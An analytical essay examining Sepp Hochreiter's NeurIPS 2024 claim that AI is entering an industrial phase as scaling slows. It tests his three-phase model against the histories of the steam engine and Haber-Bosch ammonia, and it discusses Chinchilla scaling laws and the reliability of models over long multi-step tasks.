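# Industrial AI and the claim that scaling has run its course

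## The claim that scaling is over and AI is entering an industrial phase

Industrial AI is artificial intelligence built into production, engineering, robotics, logistics, energy and scientific simulation. Since late 2024 some leading researchers have argued that AI's next advances will come from industrial AI, because building ever larger models no longer brings as much progress as it did. The clearest version comes from Sepp Hochreiter, who heads the Institute for Machine Learning at Johannes Kepler University (JKU) in Linz, Austria. He presented it in his keynote *Toward Industrial Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2024 at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference.

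In his abstract, Hochreiter wrote that a technology typically goes through basic research, scale-up and then industrial application. Many methods compete during research, few survive the scale-up, and industrial application uses a number in between. His examples were the steam engine and the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia. In AI, he wrote, the most prominent product of the scale-up was large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, yet they had "not fundamentally advanced AI itself". He wrote that the field was now moving on to robotics, the life and earth sciences, engineering and large simulations. He expected the number of methods to grow again and the field to overcome the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge.

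### What scaling means

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a transformed sum to the next layer. These weights are among the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large network has billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds examples through the network, measures the error in its outputs, called the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run the network.

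Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training. During this stage, a large language model (LLM) learns to predict the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one, in text from a very large collection. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions. Almost all LLMs are transformers, a design that relates each new token to every token before it, so long inputs take much more computation. A text of 1,000 tokens contains about half a million pairs of tokens, and a text of 10,000 tokens about fifty million. Hochreiter became known for a different design, the Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), which reads a sequence item by item and keeps a memory of fixed size. Its successor, xLSTM, extends this design.

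Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two senses of "scaling". In the narrow sense, it means pre-training a network with more parameters, data and compute while keeping the same method. In the broad sense, it means using more compute anywhere, including for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for reasoning at the time of use. OpenAI's o1, a model from autumn 2024, works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Edwards calls this "test-time scaling" in *A Bitter Lesson*, an early-2025 article for electronics engineers, and quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who wanted future models to think for hours, days or even weeks.

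Someone can think narrow scaling is finished and still expect a lot from broad scaling. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to co-found the start-up Safe Superintelligence, took roughly that position at the same conference. He announced the end of pre-training as the field knew it. According to *NeurIPS 2024 Retrospective*, a blog post by the company VERSES, he expected further progress from models that interact with one another and from computation at the time of use.

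### The argument in premises

Hochreiter's abstract is a single paragraph, and some of its steps are implicit. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Technologies pass through research, scale-up and industrial application, with high, low and medium diversity of methods.
2. AI's scale-up has largely done its work, and it did so without fundamentally advancing AI.
3. Industry makes demands that scaled-up general models do not meet.
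4. Other techniques meet those demands.

Conclusion: AI is entering an industrial phase, in which its methods will diversify.

He leaves premise 3 almost entirely unstated in the abstract, but he has stated it elsewhere. He told Edwards that speed is what matters for industrialisation, and that the transformer is "soon out of the game" as inputs grow longer. He also argued that a network with uniform resource requirements suits robots, which have to analyse very long sequences from their sensors. Netural (2026), an Austrian digital firm that invited him to a symposium in Linz, similarly says that transformers suit machines badly because they need a lot of memory and computation, and the computation grows with the square of the input's length.

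Premise 2 makes two claims that need separate support. Even if LLMs are only a very good way of storing and retrieving knowledge, their scale-up may not be complete, because a store of knowledge can keep becoming more useful for a long time without becoming a new kind of thing. "Fundamentally advanced" also has no agreed measure, and Hochreiter offers none in the abstract, so this part of the argument is hard to confirm or refute.

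The premises also depend on one another less than they appear to. Industry might need other techniques even if scaling were still working as well as before. For example, a controller on a small chip inside a robot arm that must react within milliseconds cannot rely on a giant model in a data centre, however capable. And if progress from scaling stopped tomorrow, the existing general models might still be good enough for factories. So evidence about scaling does not settle what industry should use, and a specialised model that performs best at some factory task does not show that larger models have stopped improving.

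The conclusion also doesn't follow from premise 4 alone. If one alternative design met most industrial demands, it would replace the transformer, and the diversity of methods would hardly change. Hochreiter needs the further assumption that forecasting, robot control and fluid simulation require substantially different techniques. His slides for *Three Phases of Artificial Intelligence* lend this some plausibility, since they include both xLSTM and a separate line of work on neural simulation by Johannes Brandstetter's group. But the assumption also has to hold for long enough, because Sutton's bitter lesson concerns which methods win eventually. A decade of varied industrial methods would be consistent with it if general models then overtook them.

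### A new phase is a weaker claim than the end of scaling

Hochreiter wrote in his abstract that AI is "transitioning into the third phase", but not that scaling has stopped working. Listeners came away with different impressions. VERSES attributes to him the line "LLMs are limited, scaling is over", which goes well beyond the abstract. Another attendee, Jeongwhan Choi, summarized his message as "AI does not End with Scaling" in a post reprinted in AIhub's *#NeurIPS2024 social media round-up part 1* (2024). Choi's version fits the abstract better because it allows for scaling to keep working while something else begins to matter more.

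It also fits what Hochreiter was doing that day. During the keynote his company released a 7-billion-parameter xLSTM language model, and he said that "our scaling predictions from our work have come true", according to Hannover Messe's *A large language model from Europe for the world* (2024). His 2025 slides, *Closing the Gap Between Recurrent and In-Context Learning*, include the heading "Model Sizes Decrease" and later show fitted scaling laws on which xLSTM reaches a lower loss than a transformer for the same compute. Someone who advertises a design by how well it scales cannot also hold that scaling neural networks has stopped working. The narrower position that makes sense of both is that the transformer should lose its near-monopoly and that size should no longer be the main goal.

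His argument has shifted over the years. Two weeks before NeurIPS, in the abstract of *Three Phases of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he called LLMs "sophisticated database techniques"; at NeurIPS he softened this to "highly sophisticated knowledge representation techniques". The earlier abstract gave most space to simulation, where he reported speed-ups of 1,000 to 10,000 times. *Industrial Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a lecture in Vienna that November, used time series (measurements over time, such as sensor readings or electricity demand) as its leading example and no longer included the sentence about overcoming the bitter lesson. For a talk on 17 August 2026, whose abstract appears in Maier (2026), *Recording available*, he emphasised robots that remember past situations and no longer mentioned the diversity of methods.

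The claim that the third phase is just beginning has not changed. In November 2024, Hochreiter was "beginning to develop" industrial methods, and in August 2026 the claim was that AI "is entering its third phase." These statements, about twenty months apart, don't contradict each other, since such phases may last decades, but he has named no event or date that would show the prediction had failed.

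### Four readings of "run its course"

Others have made the stronger claim outright. They mean at least four different things by it, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

One reading of the claim is that adding compute no longer produces the gains that earlier experience led developers to expect. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, argued this in *CONFIRMED* in late 2024. He cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had complained that more graphics chips were not producing matching gains in intelligence, and a journalist's report that OpenAI's unreleased Orion model showed improvement slowing down. Such reports are suggestive but second-hand. They also do not establish whether the gains fell below the forecast or shrank as the forecast may have predicted. Distinguishing the two requires comparing measured results with a forecast made beforehand.

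A second possibility is that the curve still holds but the inputs are running out. Sutskever called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that the supply had peaked. *Selected ideas from NeurIPS 2024*, a personal blog post (manuelsh, 2025), also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to have used all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier. The post also reports a reply from the AI researcher Jason Weston, who said that the leading companies train to a significant extent on closed data, which they own and keep producing, and that Sutskever had lost sight of that data when he left OpenAI. If Weston is right, the shortage is much milder for the firms that do most of the scaling than for outsiders.

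The third reading is that larger models still get better, but not by enough to repay their cost. Edwards describes spiralling training costs and energy use among the leading American providers, and Marcus, in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, adds that customers are starting to notice the limits of what they have bought. This economic reading depends on prices as much as on science, so cheaper chips or a single very valuable use could make it false without any change in how models learn.

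Finally, some abilities may be out of reach at any size. Hochreiter has come close to this view. According to stol.it, a news site in South Tyrol, he said ahead of the launch of an Austrian research programme that chatbots built on LLMs cannot think logically and have no "world knowledge". This is the boldest reading because present failures cannot establish it. That would take a reason, based on the models' design, why more of the same would never help. It is also the reading where confusing the two senses of scaling is most misleading. At NeurIPS in 2024, François Chollet said that scale alone would not solve ARC, a set of visual puzzles he created that people find easy, but that search and adaptation at the time of use would. The best model then scored 53%. Less than a week later, by manuelsh's account, OpenAI announced a score of 76% for o3, a successor to o1. Because o3 reasons at length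 before it answers, the result is consistent with what Chollet said about narrow scaling, but it counts against anyone who meant that more compute of any kind would fail.

Hochreiter's argument does not depend on the first two of these. It requires only a modest version of the others, that large general models are too slow, too costly or too unreliable for particular jobs in particular machines.

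### Made on an industrial scale, or used in industry

"Industrial" is also ambiguous. It can describe AI made on an industrial scale, with vast data centres, long training runs and, as Edwards reports, providers trying to secure electricity from nuclear power stations. Hochreiter uses it to describe AI used in industry, inside a press, a warehouse or a power grid. Making AI on an industrial scale is scaling, so a boom in data centres is not evidence that his third phase has begun.

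Interest in factories does not show that scaling is over either. *Nvidia CEO urges German manufacturers to adopt AI* (McHugh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told an investment conference in Berlin in October 2026 that "the next wave of AI is physical", naming robotics, manufacturing, cars and heavy industry. According to *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin* (Daws, 2026), the German government signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia at the same event to advance AI models for "industrial physical AI". Huang's forecast sounds much like Hochreiter's, but Nvidia sells the chips on which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models, and for Nvidia the move into factories adds to the demand for compute.

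### Who stands to gain

Hochreiter is co-founder and chief scientist of NXAI, a company in Linz that sells what his argument recommends. Hannover Messe's *Millions for XLSTM* (2024) recounts that in the summer of 2023 he presented xLSTM to 25 industry representatives at a hotel in the Arlberg and asked for more than €100 million. Nobody offered open-ended funding, but the investor Pierer, whose representative was in the room, later invested many millions. A month before the NeurIPS keynote, NXAI was again seeking about €100 million. NXAI's founder and chair, Albert Ortig, gave a version of premise 3 as the company's business case in an interview in Invest in Austria's *NXAI* (2024), describing industry as a niche that many large AI companies are "unwilling or unable to serve".

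The changing examples in his abstracts also follow the company's work fairly closely. The November 2025 lecture promoted TiRex, NXAI's forecasting model. Robot memory, an example in the August 2026 talk, became the subject of a partnership between NXAI and the robot maker NEURA Robotics that November, according to INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN's *NEURA Robotics und NXAI*. This pattern may only mean that he founded the company to pursue what he already believed.

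The laboratories that sell large models have far more money at stake. They need customers and investors to believe that the next, more expensive model will be worth having, and Marcus writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, bet the whole company on scaling. The Japan Times (2025) presented Hochreiter's approach as needing far less cash and computing power than OpenAI's or that of its French rival Mistral. If this is right, much of what the laboratories have spent on size looks less like an advantage. VERSES, the source of the bluntest quotation against scaling, also has an interest in the debate, since it promotes its own approach, modelled on natural intelligence.

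Every side has a stake in this debate, so it matters who measured the results. Hochreiter's 2025 slides cite first place for TiRex on two public leaderboards. Salesforce hosts one of them, and its own forecasting models ranked lower on it. No comparable test supports Hochreiter's claim that LLMs have not fundamentally advanced AI.

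## The three-phase model of technology, tested on steam and ammonia

Hochreiter's first premise is that, in technology generally, the diversity of methods goes from high to low to medium. He supports it with two cases. His abstracts do not define this diversity, but it most naturally means the number of substantially different techniques in serious use in a field at one time. He has become slightly more careful about how general the pattern is. In 2024 he wrote that technological change "typically" takes this course, and in the abstract for Wilhelm Exner Medal's *The Laureate’s Lecture 2025* (2025) he wrote that technological revolutions "often" do.

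In his slides, Hochreiter credits the diagrams of the phases to Gu and Koren (2024), in *Smart Factories for Mass Individualization*. Gu and Koren describe four ways of manufacturing: craft production, mass production (from Ford's moving assembly line of 1913), mass customisation with flexible machines, and an emerging fourth in which every buyer gets a unique product at an affordable price. They chart how many different products factories make, not how many techniques engineers use to make them. The two numbers can differ, since a 3D printer makes thousands of different objects by one method. Their history also ends near "full circle", with as much variety as craft production had, rather than at a medium level. Support for the premise therefore has to come from the two cases, steam and ammonia.

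### Steam engines

Hochreiter's JKU Linz slides list Hero's engine of the first century, Denis Papin's pressure cooker of 1679 and Thomas Savery's engine of 1698 under basic development. They list Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 under scaling up and James Watt's engine under industrialisation. The date given for Watt's engine, 1878, must be a misprint, because he patented it in 1769.

Newcomen's engine pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum, which lifted the pump rod at the other end of a rocking beam. The engine was simple and reliable but burned a lot of coal, because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to reheat it. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot.

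Mines soon used Newcomen's engine widely, so it was already an industrial machine in the period that Hochreiter labels scale-up. His claim about diversity fits the history better than his labels do. In *The early development of the steam engine*, Frenken and Nuvolari (2003) analysed a list of 1,369 engines that British builders put up between 1760 and 1800. They described each engine by seven features, such as high or low pressure and one or two cylinders. Only ten of the 192 possible combinations occur in the list. For each year they calculated the entropy of the designs, −Σ p ln p, where p is each design's share of the engines built. The entropy is zero if all the engines have the same design and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they are split equally between two designs.

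Before 1760 the records contain only Newcomen's basic engine, apart from a few of Savery's, which Frenken and Nuvolari exclude because they class them as pumps. Variety rose quickly from 1774, when Watt's engine began to sell alongside Newcomen's, and levelled off in the late 1780s. Over the whole forty years, their counts give an entropy of about 1.57, roughly that of five equally common designs. Diversity thus rose from low to medium as steam power spread from mines and ironworks to cotton mills, breweries and waterworks.

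Watt's engine did not replace Newcomen's in the way popular histories describe. Newcomen engines in their various versions make up 62% of the list and Watt engines 35%. Part of that lead dates from before Watt's engine was on sale, but in coal mines Newcomen's engine remained the normal choice well into the nineteenth century. It was cheaper to buy and maintain, and a colliery could fuel it with coal too poor to sell. Cotton spinners needed very smooth rotary motion and chose Watt's double-acting engine, in which steam pushes the piston in both directions. Makers of Newcomen engines responded with a two-cylinder engine that imitated it.

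The Cornish mines, where coal was expensive, complicate this picture. Watt's engine did well there, but so did Jonathan Hornblower's two-cylinder engine, which had similar fuel economy, until Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton deterred buyers with legal threats. After Watt's patent expired in 1800, Cornish engineers could modify his design freely, and from 1811 they followed one another's work in a shared publication, according to P2P Foundation's *Collective Invention of Steam Engines*. Nuvolari (2004), in *Collective invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, argues that such sharing among competing firms was a crucial source of innovation in early industrialisation. Richard Trevithick had already built a compact high-pressure engine without a condenser in the late 1790s, and he and Arthur Woolf followed with high-pressure Cornish engines in 1812 and 1814. Over the next decades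 the mines largely settled on the single-cylinder type.

So variety could fall within one district while it grew across the country. Patent law also affected the timing considerably, but the model of research, scale-up and application does not account for it.

The steam case is weakest at the beginning. The devices of Hero, Papin and Savery span more than sixteen centuries, and only Savery's found any practical use before 1712. These few devices never competed with one another, so they are poor evidence of high diversity in research.

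### Ammonia

The Haber-Bosch process, developed by the German chemical company BASF, combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia, the basis of most artificial fertiliser. Hochreiter places the basic research between 1784 and 1901, the scale-up at "1909 Haber at BASF" and the industrialisation at "1910 Carl Bosch".

These dates conflict with the histories. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (2023), Fritz Haber worked on the problem from 1903 to 1909. His work was research, but it came after the end of Hochreiter's research phase. High pressure raises the yield of ammonia and heat lowers it, but without heat the reaction is far too slow. Haber needed a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, and he needed to recirculate the unreacted gas, because a single pass converted so little of it. Early in 1909 he obtained 8%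 ammonia at 175 times atmospheric pressure and 600 °C, using the rare metal osmium as the catalyst. *The Haber-Bosch Heritage* (Appl, 1997) recounts that a successful demonstration of a small laboratory plant that April persuaded BASF to commit itself.

The scale-up began only then. Bosch needed cheap hydrogen, a usable catalyst and an apparatus that could withstand the conditions. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (Bosch, 1932), he said that his team worked on all three at the same time. The search for a catalyst is the hardest part of this history to fit to the three-phase model. Osmium worked well, but the world's supply was only a few kilograms. Alwin Mittasch led the search for a substitute and tested nearly the whole periodic table in small reactors, each holding about two grams of catalyst. By 1910 his group had tried more than 2,500 formulas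 in 6,500 runs. The breakthrough came from a Swedish iron ore that performed exceptionally well, although other samples of the same mineral failed completely. Mittasch suspected its impurities, tested them one by one, and by 1911 had a good catalyst of iron with a little alumina and potassium.

The apparatus needed almost as much invention. In 1910, the year to which Hochreiter dates industrialisation, Bosch's first two production-type steel tubes burst after 80 hours. Hydrogen had entered the hot steel and reacted with its carbon, which left the metal brittle. Copper performed even worse. Bosch solved the problem by building the wall in two parts. A thin lining of soft steel kept the gas in, and a strong outer jacket bore the pressure. Small holes in the jacket let out the hydrogen that crossed the lining. The first converter of this kind dates from March 1911, and BASF's plant at Oppau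 began production in September 1913.

Mittasch's group kept looking for a better catalyst until 1922 and found only that some calcium helped, while Bosch's engineers continued to redesign the converters. For nine years, BASF did research, scale-up and industrial production on the same process at the same time. BASF itself gives two starting dates for the industrial work, 1909 on a page about its history and 1908 in *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant*. The dates "1909, 1910" on the slides are better understood as the handover from one future Nobel laureate to another than as two phases of a technology.

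Variety came back afterwards in some parts of the plant but not in others. In the early 1920s, Luigi Casale in Italy and Georges Claude in France built plants that ran at much higher pressures, and the German Mont Cenis process used a much lower one. The source of hydrogen changed from coke to natural gas and heavy oil. But the synthesis hardly changed. Appl wrote in 1997 that every plant still had the same basic configuration as the first, with a catalyst close to the original formula, although the engineering firm Kellogg had brought a ruthenium catalyst to market in 1990. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) likewise describes the process as largely unchanged for over a century. One of the first reactors ran for 55 years and is now a monument outside BASF's headquarters.

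### The answer depends on what one counts

A defender of the model could say that Mittasch's thousands of formulas were trials rather than methods in use, so diversity was low during the scale-up. That is fair, but the same standard must then apply to the research phase, when hardly any methods are in use, and it makes early steam look almost uniform. Counting trials instead makes the ammonia scale-up look very diverse.

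The best evidence for high diversity at the start comes from looking beyond ammonia to nitrogen fixation, meaning any process that turns nitrogen from the air into usable compounds. Before Oppau opened, other companies were already fixing nitrogen commercially with electric arcs and with calcium cyanamide. BASF had its own project based on cyanides and nitrides, which Mittasch had worked on. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, the company dropped it in 1909 in favour of Haber's route. Haber-Bosch later displaced nearly all its rivals.

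| What one counts | Research | Scale-up | Industrial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine designs in use | Savery's pump | Mainly Newcomen's engine | Ten designs by 1800 |
| Routes for fixing nitrogen | Several | Several, of which BASF backed one | Almost only Haber-Bosch |
| Catalysts for ammonia | A few metals | More than 2,500 formulas | Mostly variants of one iron recipe |
| Sources of hydrogen | A minor issue | Electrolysis, then gas from coke | Coke, lignite, natural gas, heavy oil |

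No row goes from high to low to medium. Ammonia fits that sequence only if one counts routes to fixed nitrogen at the start and sources of hydrogen at the end.

AI has the same ambiguity. The transformer dominated AI's scale-up if one counts basic network designs, but developers tried many training methods and data mixtures with it. Hochreiter writes that state-space models (a family of networks related to recurrent ones) and xLSTM have also been scaled up. Either the scale-up was less uniform than his model requires, or these designs belong to the next phase and the boundary between the phases is blurred.

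### Dominant designs and lasting standards

The best-known theories on this question from economics and management research support the first half of Hochreiter's pattern much better than the second. In *Patterns of Industrial Innovation* (1978), William Abernathy and James Utterback described an early "fluid" stage in which firms try many versions of a product because neither makers nor customers know yet what it should be. Then a dominant design emerges, a combination of features that most of the market comes to expect. Product innovation slows, and firms compete on process innovation, making nearly the same thing more cheaply. In the last stage both kinds of innovation slow because product and factory fit each other so closely that any large change is expensive.

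Hochreiter agrees with Abernathy and Utterback that the diversity of methods starts high and then falls. He expects the number of methods to rise again, while they expect a mature industry to stay standardised. Ammonia synthesis closely fits their prediction.

Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman allow for variety to return, but by a different mechanism. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), their study of the American cement, glass and minicomputer industries, describes a cycle in which a breakthrough opens an "era of ferment", rival designs compete until one becomes the standard, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. On this account, methods multiply again when a new invention is much better than the old one, not when an existing technology spreads to new industries, and the renewed variety is temporary. The cycle does not explain well why Newcomen's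 engine survived for generations after Watt's condenser, which was such an invention.

Frenken and Nuvolari offer the most useful explanation for judging Hochreiter's claim. In their model, the value of a design *s* to a group of users *g* is a weighted sum, W_g(s) = Σ β_fg w_f(s), where w_f(s) is how well the design performs function *f*, such as saving fuel or running smoothly, and β_fg is how much the group cares about that function. If designers can improve each function without harming another, one design is best for everybody, however much the users differ. If functions conflict but all users weigh them the same way, several designs may coexist for a while, but the best tends to win. Variety lasts when functions conflict and users also weigh them differently. British steam met both conditions, because saving fuel required a more expensive and delicate machine, and colliery owners and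 cotton mill owners cared about different things. Ammonia producers all wanted to make the same molecule at the lowest cost, and their plants varied mainly in how they obtained hydrogen, because local fuels differed.

### What the history can support

Steam and ammonia would be weak evidence for the three-phase model even if both fitted, because Hochreiter proposed the model and chose two technologies that succeeded. He leaves out inventions that never got past scale-up, as well as obvious further tests such as electrification, which took decades to pay off in factories. He also gives no rule for telling when a phase has ended, so anyone can redraw the boundaries afterwards, as the dates for ammonia show.

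The best defence of the model is that he offers it as a heuristic, not a law. Engineers do face different problems in a laboratory, in a first plant and in an established industry. The *Award ceremony speech* for Bosch's Nobel Prize called it "a tremendous step" from the scientific basis of the synthesis to its industrial realisation. The burst tubes are a good example, since the small laboratory converters had shown no sign of the problem. Read as a heuristic, the model soundly suggests that success with chatbots does not settle whether a network will work inside a machine, and that making it work there may take real invention.

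But a heuristic like this cannot support Hochreiter's forecast that AI is now entering its third phase, because the two cases do not show how long a phase should last. Newcomen's design had almost no rivals for about sixty years before designs became more varied, and the core of the ammonia process has kept its standard form for more than a century. Neither case shows that a technology stops improving with scale once industry adopts it. Bosch's converters kept growing after Oppau opened, and above a certain size they no longer needed continuous heating because the reaction supplied enough heat.

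For AI, the premise depends on Frenken and Nuvolari's two conditions, that users differ in what they need and that the functions they want conflict. Users clearly differ, since a robot arm needs an answer within milliseconds while a car designer can wait overnight for a simulation. It is harder to say whether the functions conflict. A colliery could not quickly convert a Newcomen engine into a Watt engine, but a developer can often adapt one pre-trained network to many tasks at modest cost. If one design can be accurate, fast, small and cheap enough for all users, industry will standardise on it, as fertiliser makers did on Haber-Bosch. If improving one of these qualities keeps making another too much worse, several designs should last, though the old one may still keep most of the market, as Newcomen's did.

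## Scaling laws, diminishing returns and the supply of data and chips

Hochreiter's second premise is that AI's scale-up is largely complete. Testing it requires knowing what developers could reasonably have expected from larger models. Since 2020, they have had quantitative forecasts from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size, training data and compute. These laws concern scaling in the narrow sense.

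### The formula

The most widely used scaling law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text that the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers calculate the loss by taking the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, finding its negative natural logarithm, and averaging over the text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but no model can do that, because most sentences could continue in several ways. E is the irreducible part of the loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data.

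The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited data. A and B set how large the two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. Each term depends on only one of model size and data, so a developer needs both a bigger model and more text to reduce both terms, and both require more compute. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 6ND in total, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model must be trained on less text.

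### How researchers fitted it

The first scaling laws are older than large language models. According to the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Joel Hestness and colleagues found them in 2017 in networks for images, language and sound. Error fell as a power law, so multiplying the input by one fixed factor always multiplied the error by another. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the same kind of law held for much larger language models and advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger.

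Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind disagreed with Kaplan in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), one later team traced much of the disagreement to Kaplan's decision to leave out the parameters that turn tokens into numbers when measuring model size. Another team attributed it to the computation used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and whether researchers had tuned the training separately for each model size.

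Hoffmann's own results contained an inconsistency too. His team had estimated the best balance in three ways, and the third, which was to fit the formula above, implied about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, set out to find the reason. They worked at Epoch AI and did not have the original data, so they took the file of a published chart and recovered 240 models' size, compute and loss from the position and colour of each dot. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team later confirmed the cause. They had averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up, and the resulting numbers were so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The refitted law is

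L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

and it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods.

Fitting five constants at once remains delicate. The fitting program starts from each of 4,500 combinations of initial guesses, improves each one step by step, and keeps the best result. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the limits and spacing of this grid of guesses as entirely heuristic. The practical advice seems more reliable than the constants, since *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* changed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its guidance on how to balance model size and data.

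### What ten times the compute buys

With the refitted constants, a developer who has ten times as much compute should use slightly more than three times as many parameters and slightly more than three times as many tokens. The reducible loss then falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is the compute. The exponent works out at −0.178, and 10^(−0.178) is about 0.66, so each tenfold rise in compute removes about 34% of the reducible loss. Starting from Chinchilla, the law gives these values:

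| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 228 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 742 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 |

The first tenfold rise in compute lowers the total loss by 0.053, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023, although each takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the reducible loss takes about fifty times the compute. Diminishing returns have therefore been part of the law since 2020, and a smaller gain from the latest tenfold rise than from the previous one is what it predicts. A loss clearly above the curve would be evidence against the law, but the reports about OpenAI's Orion that Marcus cited in 2024 did not include such a measurement.

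The law is much less reliable for estimating how much improvement is left. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, which is about two-thirds of the reducible loss in the table's last row. Hoffmann's original constants put E at 1.69, which would leave considerably more to gain. The last row also describes a model about 150 times larger than the largest in Hoffmann's fit.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Toby Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, argues that scaling can be a bad investment even if the scaling laws hold. He is neutral on whether the official laws will continue to hold. He says that steady gains have come from exponentially increasing inputs, which cannot keep growing forever, and that adding chips to pre-training is already "running out of steam" as a way of getting more useful abilities. He expects the same to happen soon to reinforcement learning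 and to reasoning at the time of use. A plot of the loss cannot refute this claim about usefulness, because the claim depends on how much a small drop in loss is worth.

### Small gains over long tasks

One reason to think that small gains are worth a lot is that useful work often consists of many steps. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of finishing t steps is then p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task the model can finish with a chosen success rate s. The answer is

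H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has even odds (s = 0.5) of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same odds on a task of about 693 steps. The feasible task length grows tenfold, but a test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, which looks like stagnation.

The calculation is correct. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a task ten times as long requires an error rate one-tenth as high, but the amount of compute this takes can't be determined from a scaling law for loss. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, ten times the compute would lengthen feasible tasks by only about half, and tasks ten times as long would need roughly 400,000 times the compute. On that assumption, returns to compute would still diminish despite compounding over many steps. Training compute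 has grown about fivefold a year, which would lengthen feasible tasks by a third each year. But Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by the evaluation group METR in which the length of software tasks that models can complete doubled every seven months. So either errors per step fall much faster than the reducible loss, or something besides pre-training compute produced most of the improvement.

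The required success rate matters just as much, particularly in industry, where few factories would accept 50%. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can complete only about ten steps if the whole task has to succeed 99% of the time.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how models behave over many steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is a failure to carry out known instructions. The models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and had to answer without intermediate reasoning.

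All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the chance of a correct total fell below 50% within 15 turns even for the best model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would not have fallen to about 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for substantially more turns than smaller ones, and the gains from size did not appear to diminish, though the researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per model family.

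The shortfall arose because accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. The longer input explains some of the decline. To look for another cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mix of correct and wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. The model made more errors when they had planted more. They call this self-conditioning, and a plausible explanation is that a network trained to produce the likeliest continuation of a text will follow mistakes with more mistakes. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the long input almost perfectly when the earlier answers were correct, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

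Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason first were as accurate after a record of wrong answers as after a correct one. A further test measured the longest list of words, given all at once, that models could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without intermediate reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters failed beyond about six words. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These 2025 results support scaling in both senses, but the largest improvement came from reasoning and the training for it. Taking a majority vote among several parallel answers from a model helped only marginally.

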